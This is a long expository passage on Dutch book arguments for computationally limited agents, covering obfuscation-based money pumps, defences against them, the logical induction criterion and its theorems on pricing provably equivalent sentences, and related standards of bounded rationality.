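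Researchers showed in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything except the outputs, as Vitalik (2026) explains in *Obfuscation*. They then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no feasible test can determine which of them an obfuscated version came from.

An adversary could obfuscate the same circuit twice and get two circuits that look unrelated but that it knows are equivalent. The obfuscation guarantee doesn't quite ensure that the agent can't discover the equivalence, because it covers only circuits with the same outputs. The adversary also needs the agent to be unable to rule out an input on which the two circuits differ.

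An adversary can hide whether two circuits are equivalent by using a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from a random one. The adversary starts with a circuit C and builds a variant that gives the opposite answer whenever the generator turns the input into a particular string *y*. If *y* is random, almost certainly no input produces it, so the variant has the same outputs as C, and the agent can't tell the two apart after obfuscation. If the adversary made *y* from a secret seed, the variant differs from C on that seed. The agent can't tell whether *y* is random or came from a seed, so it can't tell whether the obfuscated circuit has an exception.

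This hides the equivalence completely but needn't create much of a price gap. Running both circuits on the agent's 10,000 scenarios will almost never reveal a difference in one row out of 2²⁰⁰, so the agent will give them the same price. That price is exactly right if the circuits are equivalent and very nearly right if they are not. To create a large gap, the adversary has to make the ticket depend on whether the circuits are equivalent, as in "the mill stays open and these two circuits agree on every input", which the agent's scenarios can't help it price.

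Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to obfuscate any circuit of polynomial size, provided that four things remain hard even for programs allowed considerably more than polynomial time:

- finding a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error ("learning with errors");
- finding a secret from linear equations of which a small share are wrong;
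- telling related elements from unrelated ones in certain algebraic groups used in cryptography;
- telling the output of a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator from a random string.

Learning with errors has held up well so far. It is closely connected to problems about unstructured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptography reviewers, Anthropic reported no better attack on cryptosystems based on these lattices, by ordinary or quantum computer. A large quantum computer would break the assumption about algebraic groups.

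Obfuscation is also far too slow to use. Vitalik (2026) notes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that running one of the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A faster design called diamond iO was still infeasible in July 2026, and it relies on less tested assumptions. For now, a money pump built on a pair of secret primes is a much greater threat to an agent than one built on obfuscation.

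### What the agent can do about it

The simplest defence is to refuse any sentence of an unfamiliar kind. This stops the prime trap, but the agent still needs a class of sentences that is both safe and useful. Lingamneni shows that Dutch books are easy to find when all tickets are on basic sentences and their negations, because sorting the tickets by event and comparing prices is enough. With two-part sentences, the problem is already NP-complete.

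Georgakopoulos and colleagues found an easy case, in which the sentences have at most two parts and the links between basic sentences never form a loop. An agent that kept to this class could price "the mill or the port stays open" and "the port or the bank stays open". It would then have to refuse "the bank or the mill stays open", even if a customer had a good reason to want it. Refusing also means missing profitable trades, such as Elga's pair of bets.

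Separate buying and selling prices are more flexible, but the margins may have to be very wide. In the prime trap, a ticket on B is worth either as much as a ticket on A or nothing. If the agent trades A at 60 cents, it is safe only if it pays nothing for B and charges at least 60 cents for it, which is close to refusing to trade B. If it instead buys B at 10 cents and sells it at 25, the adversary makes 35 cents a pair when the digit is 3, and can sell the agent a worthless ticket for 10 cents when it isn't.

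Limits on stakes cap the loss from any one sentence. If the agent trades at most 20 tickets per sentence, a price gap of 45 cents costs it $9. But the adversary can make a new N in less than a second, and a thousand of them would cost the agent $9,000. The agent therefore needs to limit each customer's trading, or its own total trading, which also restricts honest customers.

The agent can also stop trading with anyone who keeps winning, as Demski suggested. Suppose the adversary buys tickets like B five times and reveals the primes after each trade, and the digit is 3 every time. The chance of this by luck is 1 in 1,024. If the agent stops there, it has lost a total of $2.25 if it traded one ticket per round, and proportionally more if it traded more. But it would also turn away about ten of every 10,000 honest customers who made five such trades, because they had been lucky.

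A patient adversary can avoid this test by keeping the primes secret until the mill's fate is known and making thousands of trades in the meantime. It can also trade under several names or lose on purpose now and then. The agent does better if it treats the request as evidence. Someone who brings a 600-digit number and asks to buy B probably knows the digit, so the agent can raise its selling price towards 60 cents before the first trade. An honest customer who wants the same ticket must then pay the higher price too.

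## Adversaries limited to polynomial time

The defences so far try to keep the adversary from trading or to cap its winnings. Another approach lets the agent lose money for a while, provided it learns from its losses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed this approach in *Logical Induction* for an agent that prices every sentence of a formal language and revises its prices every day. Like Eells, they thought the ordinary Dutch book argument demands too much of real agents. Their logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit from the agent's prices. A sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

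### Prices and proofs, day by day

In this theory, a market is a sequence of daily price lists that a computer program can produce. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column for each day. The agent has to trade tickets at the prices in the latest column, in whatever quantity a trader wants, with the same price for buying and selling.

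The deductive process is a separate program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. It could represent a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most *n* characters. The agent has to price all other sentences without the help of a proof.

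The theory values unsettled tickets using worlds, each of which makes every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on a given day if it makes every sentence published by then true and treats "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. Plausible worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that a public list determines which ones remain and all of them obey truth-table logic. The two long sentences about fifty businesses have the same truth value in every plausible world from the first day, however hard it is to discover that they are equivalent. Sentences whose equivalence can be proved only with first-order logic or arithmetic can differ in truth value in plausible worlds until the deductive process has published enough theorems.

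A trader's holdings therefore have a range of plausible values. In the earlier trade, where the trader sells one sentence at 60 cents and buys the other at 45 cents, the range is −85 to +115 cents until the list implies that the two sentences are equivalent. After that, the only plausible value is 15 cents.

The range can narrow without any ticket paying out. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but don't prove or refute either sentence on its own. A trader buys ten tickets on each, at 20 and 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes that at least one of the sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even though the bets will never settle. This way of counting also removes the need for the cash reserve in the Goldbach example, because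 a ticket that has not paid yet still counts towards the trader's worth.

### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that takes the day number and writes a trading strategy for that day. Its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the day number. If the limit is the square of the day number, for instance, the trader has a million steps on day 1,000 and four million on day 2,000.

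The strategy is a formula that sets how many tickets to buy or sell on each sentence, based on the prices so far. The formula can add and multiply prices and fractions, take the larger of two numbers, and divide by numbers that are at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small enough change in prices cannot make the size of an order jump.

One strategy in *Logical Induction* compares the prices of a sentence and its double negation, buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It doesn't require estimating whether the sentence is true or interpreting what it means. The number of tickets it trades each way equals the price gap in dollars. If the prices are 60 and 45 cents, it trades 0.15 of a ticket each way and makes 2.25 cents. If the gap is 1 cent, it trades 0.01 of a ticket each way and makes 0.01 cents.

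A trader exploits the market if the plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, meaning that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader's worst plausible position is a loss of $9.50, on day 19. From day 20 on, each purchase adds 50 cents to its worth in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market.

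The values only need to be unlimited in some plausible worlds. For example, the axioms might never refute a sentence whose price keeps falling towards zero. A trader can buy one ticket when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, without ever spending more than a dollar in total. In the worlds where the sentence is true, the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit. This counts as exploitation even if no ticket ever pays out, so the criterion rules out some prices that expose the agent to no sure loss.

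### Why the criterion tolerates some sure losses

The criterion also permits some sure losses. If the agent prices the mill and port sentences at 60 and 45 cents for a single day, a trader can sell it ten thousand pairs and make $1,500. The agent can still meet the criterion because this loss is finite.

A stricter rule that forbade any sure profit by a polynomial-time trader would again require logical omniscience, because a limit on running time does not limit the facts already written into a program. In Savage's example of a remote digit of pi, ten very short programs can each buy the ticket for a different digit, and one of them buys the right one. Nobody knows which program that is, but it runs quickly and will profit unless the right ticket already costs a dollar. The same argument applies to any other single fact. Garrabrant and colleagues use this freedom in their own proofs when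 they write into a trader's program the day on which it should start trading.

No computer could follow the stricter rule. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, even if only the sentences that the axioms prove must have probability 1. If every true sentence of arithmetic must have probability 1, the language of arithmetic cannot even define the probabilities. A computable market can at best approach coherent prices over time.

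A finite program can't store a separate answer for each mistake in an endless series, so a trader that profits from such a series must use a pattern it can compute quickly. The agent could have learned that pattern too.

### A trader for equivalent pairs

Suppose two firms have each written a slow program that calculates the shortest time in which the port could unload the first *n* ships on a long list. The programs use different methods but always agree. On day *n*, a trader looks at this pair:

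- Aₙ: "For *n* ships, the first program's answer is an even number of minutes."
- Bₙ: "For *n* ships, the second program's answer is an even number of minutes."

The trader can write these sentences down almost instantly, but the deductive process can connect them only by running both programs, so the proof comes much later. For simplicity, suppose it always arrives on day 10*n*.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that never has more than one ticket's worth of bets awaiting proof. The same idea works for pairs. Each day the trader does the following:

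1. It writes down the day's pair.
2. It checks which of its earlier pairs the deductive process has shown to be equivalent. It has time only for short checks, so it may notice a proof late, but it never counts a pair as proved too early.
3. It subtracts the pairs still awaiting proof from a limit of one. If nothing is left, it does not trade.
4. Otherwise it compares the prices. If the gap is 10 cents or more, it sells the dearer ticket and buys the cheaper one, up to what is left of the limit. If the gap is 5 cents or less, it does nothing. Between 5 and 10 cents, the amount rises steadily, so the strategy is continuous.

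If the agent prices Aₙ at 60 cents and Bₙ at 45 every day, and the trader notices each proof on the day it appears, its first four trades go like this:

| Day | Earlier trades now proved | Profit already certain | Lowest plausible value after the day's trade | Highest plausible value after the day's trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −85 cents | +115 cents |
| 10 | 1 | 15 cents | −70 cents | +130 cents |
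| 100 | 2 | 30 cents | −55 cents | +145 cents |
| 1,000 | 3 | 45 cents | −40 cents | +160 cents |

The trader's holdings are never worth less than −85 cents, and their value has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. But it needs ten thousand trades to make $1,500, which takes until day 10^10,000. If it put its winnings into larger trades, always trading as much as it could without risking a total loss of more than 85 cents, it would pass $1,500 after 47 trades, on day 10^47.

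The trader has to wait for proofs because otherwise its possible losses would have no limit. Suppose it traded one pair every day. By day 1,000, the deductive process would have confirmed 100 pairs, for a certain profit of $15. The other 900 could still lose 85 cents each, so the lowest plausible value of the trader's holdings would be −$750 and would keep falling. Such a trader does not exploit the market, even though every trade eventually makes a profit.

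The trader can still exploit an agent that lets the gap open only occasionally. If a gap of 10 cents or more keeps recurring, however rarely, it will eventually appear when the trader has no pairs awaiting proof.

A shrinking gap may be safe, depending on how fast it shrinks. A trader can keep trading as the gap shrinks by lowering the thresholds in step 4. If the gap starts at 15 cents and halves with each trade, the profits from trading one pair at a time add up to 30 cents, or about 32 cents if the trader reinvests the winnings. If the gap is instead 15 cents divided by the number of the trade, the total grows without limit, though it takes 12,367 trades to reach $1.50. For pairs that are unproved at the time of the trade, the agent is safe from this trader if the gaps the trader trades on have a finite sum.

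The agent has to price pairs more consistently when the deductive process has already proved them equivalent. A trader takes no risk on these pairs, so it can trade on more than one. When the price gap halves, the trader can trade twice as many tickets and still make 15 cents every day.

### Why orders must not jump

In this theory the prices depend on the traders' orders, and the orders depend on the prices. This could leave the agent with no safe price. The language of arithmetic contains a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Suppose a trader buys a ticket on it at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. If the agent posts 49 cents, the sentence is true and the trader makes 51 cents. If it posts 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader makes 50 cents.

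Requiring strategies to be continuous rules this trader out. A continuous strategy that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between, and the agent can post that price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. Given a new sentence of this kind each day, a logical inductor posts prices ever closer to 50 cents, so close that no permitted trader can profit by trading on whether a price is above or below that.

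### Constructing the prices

*Logical Induction* also describes a program that meets the criterion for any deductive process. The program receives only the theorems that the process publishes, which could be written in code, such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". It sets prices by simulating traders.

The construction starts with a single trader, whose strategy determines how many tickets on each sentence it would buy or sell at any trial prices. A rule then raises each sentence's price by the number of tickets the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, keeping the price between zero and 1 dollar. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy at 1 dollar or sell at zero, and neither of those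 trades can make money.

The same method works for several traders at once if their orders are added together. Suppose one trader thinks a ticket on A is worth 60 cents, and buys a number of tickets equal to 0.60 minus A's price in dollars. A second follows the same rule for B, which it values at 45 cents. A third sells the more expensive ticket and buys the cheaper one, each in a quantity equal to the price difference in dollars.

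| Traders present | Price of A | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| The first two | 60 cents | 45 cents |
| All three | 55 cents | 50 cents |
| All three, with the gap trader ordering seven times as much | 53 cents | 52 cents |

In the middle row, the gap trader sells 0.05 of a ticket on A to the first trader and buys 0.05 of a ticket on B from the second. The orders cancel, so the agent has nothing at stake. If A and B are equivalent, the gap trader makes a quarter of a cent at the expense of the other two. If this happened every day, those two would together lose a dollar every 400 days.

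The program also has to stop bad traders from losing without limit, since their losses could pay for another trader's unlimited gains. It gives each trader a budget of *b* dollars and scales down any trade that could take the trader's plausible worth below −*b*. If the trader's original strategy would already have lost *b* dollars in some plausible world, the program permanently blocks its trades. No one knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the program includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

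Finally, the program combines all the polynomial-time traders. It can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping each program when its time is up. Trader number *k* joins on day *k*, and the program multiplies the orders of its copy with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*). These weights add up to 1. On day *n*, the program searches for prices at which the combination can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world, so the combination gains less than a dollar over all time.

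That also limits what any one trader can gain. After weighting, the budgets limit the other copies' total losses to $2, and the combination gains less than $1, so no single copy can ever gain more than $3, or 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars before weighting. Garrabrant and colleagues need only that this bound is finite. The trader for equivalent pairs never risks more than 85 cents, so a budget of $1 is enough for it. If it is tenth on the list, it can make at most 3 × 2^11 = $6,144 after it joins, which is the profit from 40,960 trades at 15 cents each.

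A realistic list would put this trader much later. If its code were 1,000 bits long and the list were ordered by length, the trader's number could have about 300 digits. The guaranteed limit on its profit would then be far larger than all the money in the world, and the program might not consider the trader until long after the universe had ended.

### Running time and convergence

To set the prices for day *n*, the program runs up to *n* traders and checks their budgets against every plausible combination of truth values for the sentences they have traded. The number of combinations can double with each extra sentence. The program then tries one set of prices after another until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but give no formula for it, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the trial prices. They did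 not intend the program for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical ones.

A better design could save some of this work, but a logical inductor for arithmetic always needs more time than the traders it resists. Suppose a polynomial-time program could calculate each day's prices. A trader could run that program first to find the price of the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell one ticket and win at least 50 cents. Such an order is continuous because it does not depend on the price. By waiting for a proof before each new trade, the trader would exploit the market.

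A trader in this theory can't keep the kind of secret that made the prime trap work, because its program is on the list and the inductor runs it before setting prices. The trader can't make random choices either, since the day number determines its strategy. So an adversary that picks its primes at random is not on the list, and the criterion doesn't protect the agent from it.

The other weakness is that no one can say in general how long the prices take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1 dollar. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, which no program can do. One could search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the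 price was more than that margin below 1 dollar. Finding a proof would show that the sentence is a theorem, and finding such a day would show that it isn't. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1 dollar.

The same argument applies to price gaps. A sentence is a theorem exactly when it is provably equivalent to "0 = 0", whose price approaches a dollar. So no program can calculate, for every pair of provably equivalent sentences, a date after which the gap will stay below a given size. An agent could know that its prices meet the criterion without knowing how long a particular gap will last.

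### Faster, slower and smaller versions

Polynomial time was chosen partly for convenience. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that it is "not crucial to the definition". The same construction works with traders whose running time grows only in proportion to the day number. Each day's prices should then take less computation, but they resist exploitation by fewer trading strategies.

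An ordinary logical inductor contains a stronger one. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we keep only the prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^*n*) for each *n*), even traders that run in exponential time cannot exploit them. Such a trader's computation grows quickly from turn to turn, but the day number grows faster. The fifth turn already falls on day 4,294,967,296, and eventually the computation time is within a polynomial of the day number. A polynomial-time trader can therefore copy the exponential-time trader on those days and do nothing on the others. If the exponential-time trader could exploit the selected prices, its copy could exploit the original market. The drawback of this extra security is an even longer wait between usable price lists.

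Several related theories reduce the computation by changing the task. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with choices instead of prices. Its agent faces a series of decisions and must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which options give high rewards, and follow those whose promised rewards materialize. Agents with limited computing power can satisfy this requirement. Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005, is closer to the method for setting prices. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys algorithms of this type, which choose each prediction to correct past mistakes and have guarantees that hold whatever the outcomes. They suit problems where the forecaster learns the outcomes as it goes along, which an agent pricing unproved sentences often does not.

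The original criterion is still used as a theoretical model. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. Levine's example is a program that has to predict whether another program will cooperate with it and has not yet found a proof either way.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) borrows the idea of limited traders for a test that a computer can run, and applies it to language models. Each trader can use at most *k* sentences at a time, linked by rules from a fixed list, and can trade at most one ticket in total. An agent passes if no trader can guarantee a profit above some small amount. For a fixed *k*, a program can check this in polynomial time, whereas Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that checking for full coherence is NP-complete.

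A trader limited to two sentences can exploit an agent that prices two equivalent sentences at 60 and 45 cents. Selling the agent half a ticket on the first and buying half a ticket on the second gives a sure profit of 7.5 cents. The same trader would miss three sentences priced at 80 cents each that can't all be true, because no two of them conflict. A trader allowed three sentences, and given a rule that these three can't all be true, can sell the agent a third of a ticket on each for a sure profit of about 13 cents.

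The test is fast partly because the logical work is done in advance. A trader can use the equivalence of A and B only if it follows from the rules on the list or someone has already certified it. An agent can therefore pass while assigning very different values to two sentences that no one yet knows to be equivalent. A logical inductor has no such list and has to learn patterns of equivalence from traders that profit from them.

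## What the polynomial-time test demands

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem, called affine provability induction, about how closely a logical inductor's prices for equivalent sentences must come to agree. The theorem is about portfolios that each combine a fixed sum of money with some tickets bought or sold.

Suppose a polynomial-time procedure writes down one portfolio a day, and no portfolio exceeds some fixed size. Suppose also that every portfolio is worth exactly *b* dollars in every world consistent with the axioms. Then the price of the *n*th portfolio on day *n* approaches *b* dollars as *n* grows. If the portfolios are instead worth at least *b* dollars in every such world, their prices may stay above *b*, but any shortfall shrinks to zero. The limit on size matters because small gaps add up. A gap of a tenth of a cent on each of a million pairs comes to $1,000.

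For two equivalent sentences Aₙ and Bₙ, the portfolio is one ticket bought on Aₙ and one sold on Bₙ. The payouts cancel in every consistent world, so *b* is zero. If Pₙ is the price list for day *n*, the theorem gives

Pₙ(Aₙ) − Pₙ(Bₙ) → 0 as *n* grows.

For any margin, such as one cent, there is a day after which every new pair on the list has a smaller gap than that on its own day. The same theorem covers other logical relations:

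| What the axioms prove about the *n*th group | Portfolio | Value in every consistent world | Prices on day *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent | Buy Aₙ, sell Bₙ | $0 | The gap tends to zero |
| Aₙ implies Bₙ | Buy Bₙ, sell Aₙ | $0 or $1 | Any excess of Aₙ's price over Bₙ's tends to zero |
| Exactly one of three sentences is true | Buy all three | $1 | The sum tends to $1 |
| Exactly three of seven sentences are true | Buy all seven | $3 | The sum tends to $3 |

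### Equal prices before the proof

In the example of the two programs for unloading ships, the proof that they agree about the first *n* ships arrived on day 10*n*. If the proof time instead doubled with each extra ship, the proof for the thousandth pair would arrive after about 2^1,000 days, but the gap on the *n*th pair, measured on day *n*, would still have to tend to zero. This holds even if the axioms can't prove that the two programs always agree, as long as they prove each case separately.

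Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking results from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often supplied no proofs. After enough results have held up, Hardy can trust the next one long before he can check it.

The pair's number does not have to match the day. A procedure that can write the *n*th pair in polynomial time can also write pair number *n*² in polynomial time, so the gap on that pair, measured on day *n*, also tends to zero.

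Equal prices need not be accurate. The agent can price both sentences about the port at 50 cents until the programs finish running. For a series of digits further and further along in pi, a related theorem requires the price of "this digit is a 7" to approach 10 cents, provided no method available to the traders predicts the digits better than chance. So for such a series, the criterion eventually requires the 10-cent price that seemed reasonable for Savage's digit. The price of "this digit is a 3" also approaches 10 cents, although the two sentences can't both be true. Equal prices are therefore poor evidence that an agent has noticed that two sentences are equivalent.

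### Where a fixed pair ends up

Every sentence's price eventually settles. If the price of A kept swinging between 45 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying a ticket near the bottom of each swing and selling it near the top. The trader has to hold at most one ticket at a time. Otherwise it might buy ten tickets before one rise, a hundred before the next and a thousand before the one after that, and its possible losses would also be unlimited.

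The settled prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, by a theorem called limit coherence. Each fixed pair of provably equivalent sentences therefore ends with the same price. If two such sentences, A and B, settled at 60 and 45 cents, a trader could wait until both prices were nearly still and the deductive process had published enough to prove the equivalence. It could then make about 15 cents a day without risk by selling A and buying B.

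Limit coherence also applies to sentences that will never be proved or refuted. Given the other usual axioms of set theory, the prices of the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma must converge to the same limit. If those axioms are consistent, that limit lies strictly between zero and a dollar.

On its own, limit coherence is a weak requirement for an agent that is still reasoning. An agent could leave A at 60 cents and B at 45 until someone published the proof, then make the prices equal, and do the same with every other pair. In 2012, Demski had already described a program whose prices are coherent in the limit. Affine provability induction is more demanding because it requires the agent to close price gaps before the proofs arrive.

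Garrabrant and colleagues derive the stronger result from the limiting prices. Aₙ and Bₙ will end at the same price, so any gap between their prices today must eventually close. A trader can sell the more expensive ticket, buy the cheaper one and reverse both trades when the gap closes, without waiting for a proof. If gaps of some fixed size kept appearing, this trader would exploit the market. The argument covers late gaps as well as early ones, so the largest gap on the *n*th pair from day *n* onwards also tends to zero.

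### What the theorems leave open

None of this limits the gap on a particular day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is, by another theorem called closure under finite perturbations. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23. An agent could also price the mill and port sentences at 60 and 45 cents for its first million days, since its losses in that time would still be finite.

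So no finite record of prices can show whether an agent meets the criterion. An agent might post a million sensible price lists and then nonsense forever, or begin to behave like a logical inductor only after a million lists of nonsense.

The largest gap on each day's list doesn't shrink to zero either. In the program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any given day, so infinitely many theorems are priced at zero, while the price of "0 = 0" approaches a dollar. On every sufficiently late day, some provably equivalent sentences are therefore priced almost a dollar apart.

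A logical inductor for arithmetic can't avoid pricing some provably equivalent sentences far apart. Suppose that on some day "0 = 0" costs 98 cents and "0 = 1" costs 2 cents. If all provably equivalent sentences were less than 48 cents apart, every theorem would cost more than 50 cents and every refutable sentence less. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by looking up their prices. No program can do that, even if it is allowed to give any answer for sentences that are neither. So the prices of at least one equivalent pair differ by at least 48 cents that day. The theorem still holds because the badly priced pairs keep changing, and no polynomial-time procedure can keep outputting them on the days when they are badly priced.

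A polynomial-time procedure can eventually list every provably equivalent pair by searching for proofs and writing down a pair whenever it finds one. On days when it finds none, it can list a trivial pair, such as "0 = 0" and itself. This method lists each pair only after finding its proof. To list a pair earlier, the procedure needs a pattern that picks out equivalent sentences without proving them equivalent. If no polynomial-time procedure can list a pair by day *n*, the theorem implies nothing about that pair's prices on day *n*.

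The equivalence must also be provable. "The axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction" has the same truth value as "0 = 0" if the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so the price of the first sentence settles below a dollar and stays below the price of "0 = 0".

### An adversary with secret random choices

Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a logical inductor could be given one random bit a day, but they do not discuss an adversary that keeps its random choices secret. The following analysis extends their definitions to that case and is not their result.

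Suppose the adversary repeats the prime trap every day, with a new product Nₙ of two secret primes on day *n*. The agent prices A, "the mill stays open", at 60 cents. As before, the smaller prime always ends in 3, so the day's sentence Bₙ, "the mill stays open and the smaller prime factor of Nₙ ends in 3", is provably equivalent to A. But a procedure given only the day number can't output Nₙ, so the theorem doesn't cover this list of pairs.

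The theorem would apply if the adversary computed all its primes in polynomial time from one secret seed, because some trader's program would contain that seed and could list every pair. But with a 256-bit seed the guarantee would be of no practical use, because there are about 10^77 possible seeds and the agent might lose money for an extremely long time before it gave the right trader enough weight.

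Now suppose the primes are truly random, but the traders see Nₙ before they place their orders. A trader can then write down each Bₙ, although it can't factor Nₙ to find that day's primes. Once enough of the adversary's past primes had been revealed, the trader could learn that Bₙ always turns out to be equivalent to A, because the adversary always chooses a 3. If the theorem carries over to this setting, as seems likely, the agent's price for Bₙ must approach 60 cents.

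It can hide this pattern by tossing a coin. On heads the smaller prime ends in 3, and on tails it ends in 7. Suppose the agent can't tell from Nₙ which digit it is, and posts a price of *x* cents for Bₙ, where *x* is between 0 and 60.

- On heads, Bₙ is equivalent to A. The adversary sells A at 60 cents and buys Bₙ at *x*, for a sure gain of 60 − *x* cents.
- On tails, Bₙ is false. The adversary sells Bₙ at *x* cents and never has to pay out, for a sure gain of *x* cents.

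The adversary gains 30 cents a day on average, whatever *x* is, so no method of choosing a single price can protect an agent that has to trade with it. The agent needs enough computing power to find the digit, or it must be allowed to refuse the trade or charge a margin. The days on which the coin lands heads form a list of equivalent pairs, but only the adversary can pick them out in time to trade.

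### Other standards for limited agents

Before the theory of logical induction, researchers had proposed conditions on the prices an agent posts while it is still reasoning, as well as on its final prices. Uniform coherence was one such condition. Demski noted in 2015 that no Dutch book argument then supported it.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a condition of the same kind, inductive coherence, which has three parts:

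- The price of a contradiction tends to zero.
- If a polynomial-time procedure lists sentences that each provably imply the next, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* settles down.
- If such a procedure lists groups of three sentences, exactly one of which is provably true in each group, the three prices in the *n*th group on day *n* add up to an amount that tends to a dollar.

These conditions already force the prices of equivalent sentences towards each other. Exactly one of Aₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction is true. If Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent, exactly one of Bₙ, not-Aₙ and a contradiction is also true. The total price of each set must approach a dollar, and the sets differ only in Aₙ and Bₙ, so the difference between the prices of Aₙ and Bₙ tends to zero. Inductive coherence therefore requires the same of a listed series of equivalent pairs as affine provability induction does.

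Every logical inductor is inductively coherent, so if a market breaks inductive coherence, some polynomial-time trader can exploit it. Demski had found this kind of support missing for uniform coherence.

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed a standard for choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round, their agent picks one option from a finite set, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises must grow without limit. In effect, the agent may ignore a generous promise only if it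 has good evidence that the promise is false.

Suppose that in every round the agent can keep a contract clause worth 60 cents, or pay 2 cents to replace it with an equivalent one. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward, its long-run average reward is at least that amount. Keeping the clause guarantees 60 cents and replacing it yields only 58, so the share of rounds in which the agent pays must tend to zero.

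Yet the definition also implies that the agent never completely stops paying fees. One simple hypothesis always recommends the swap and promises 90 cents. The agent can't match that promise without overestimating its rewards, so it has to test the hypothesis infinitely often, at 2 cents a time. If it does so in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will have paid 1,000 fees, or $20, by round 1,000,000. The average fee per round approaches zero, but the total grows without bound. The standard also doesn't require the agent to price two equivalent sentences side by side, since the agent makes only one estimate per round.

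Demski's suggestion that an agent should lose only a bounded amount before it learns is stricter about total losses, but it doesn't require any two sentences to have equal prices on any day. An agent can keep its price gaps if they shrink fast enough for its total losses to stay finite. The agent that keeps paying 2 cents to test the same false promise fails this standard.

Logical inductors meet a version of this standard, although the limit on their losses can be enormous and applies to each trader separately. An agent that loses at most $10 to each trader can still lose any amount in total if new traders keep arriving.

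On Demski's view, the only difference between the laws of probability and the lessons an agent learns by losing bets is that the agent was confident of the laws from the start. An agent with enough computing power can insist on those laws in every case, while one with less can avoid the Dutch books that are easy to compute and try to learn from the rest.

### From safe prices to rational ones

The case for the criterion as a standard of rationality resembles the original Dutch book argument. If an adversary with modest computing power can make unlimited profit from an agent's prices while risking only a limited amount, something is wrong with the prices. The construction of a logical inductor shows that an agent can avoid this fault, just as Kemeny and Lehman's converse showed that an agent with coherent prices can avoid a Dutch book.

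Garrabrant and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on anyone losing money. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner about logic, and designed their program to have only two of them, which were that it is computable and that no feasible strategy can run a Dutch book against it. Ten others followed, including coherence in the limit and approximate coherence before then. They conclude that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

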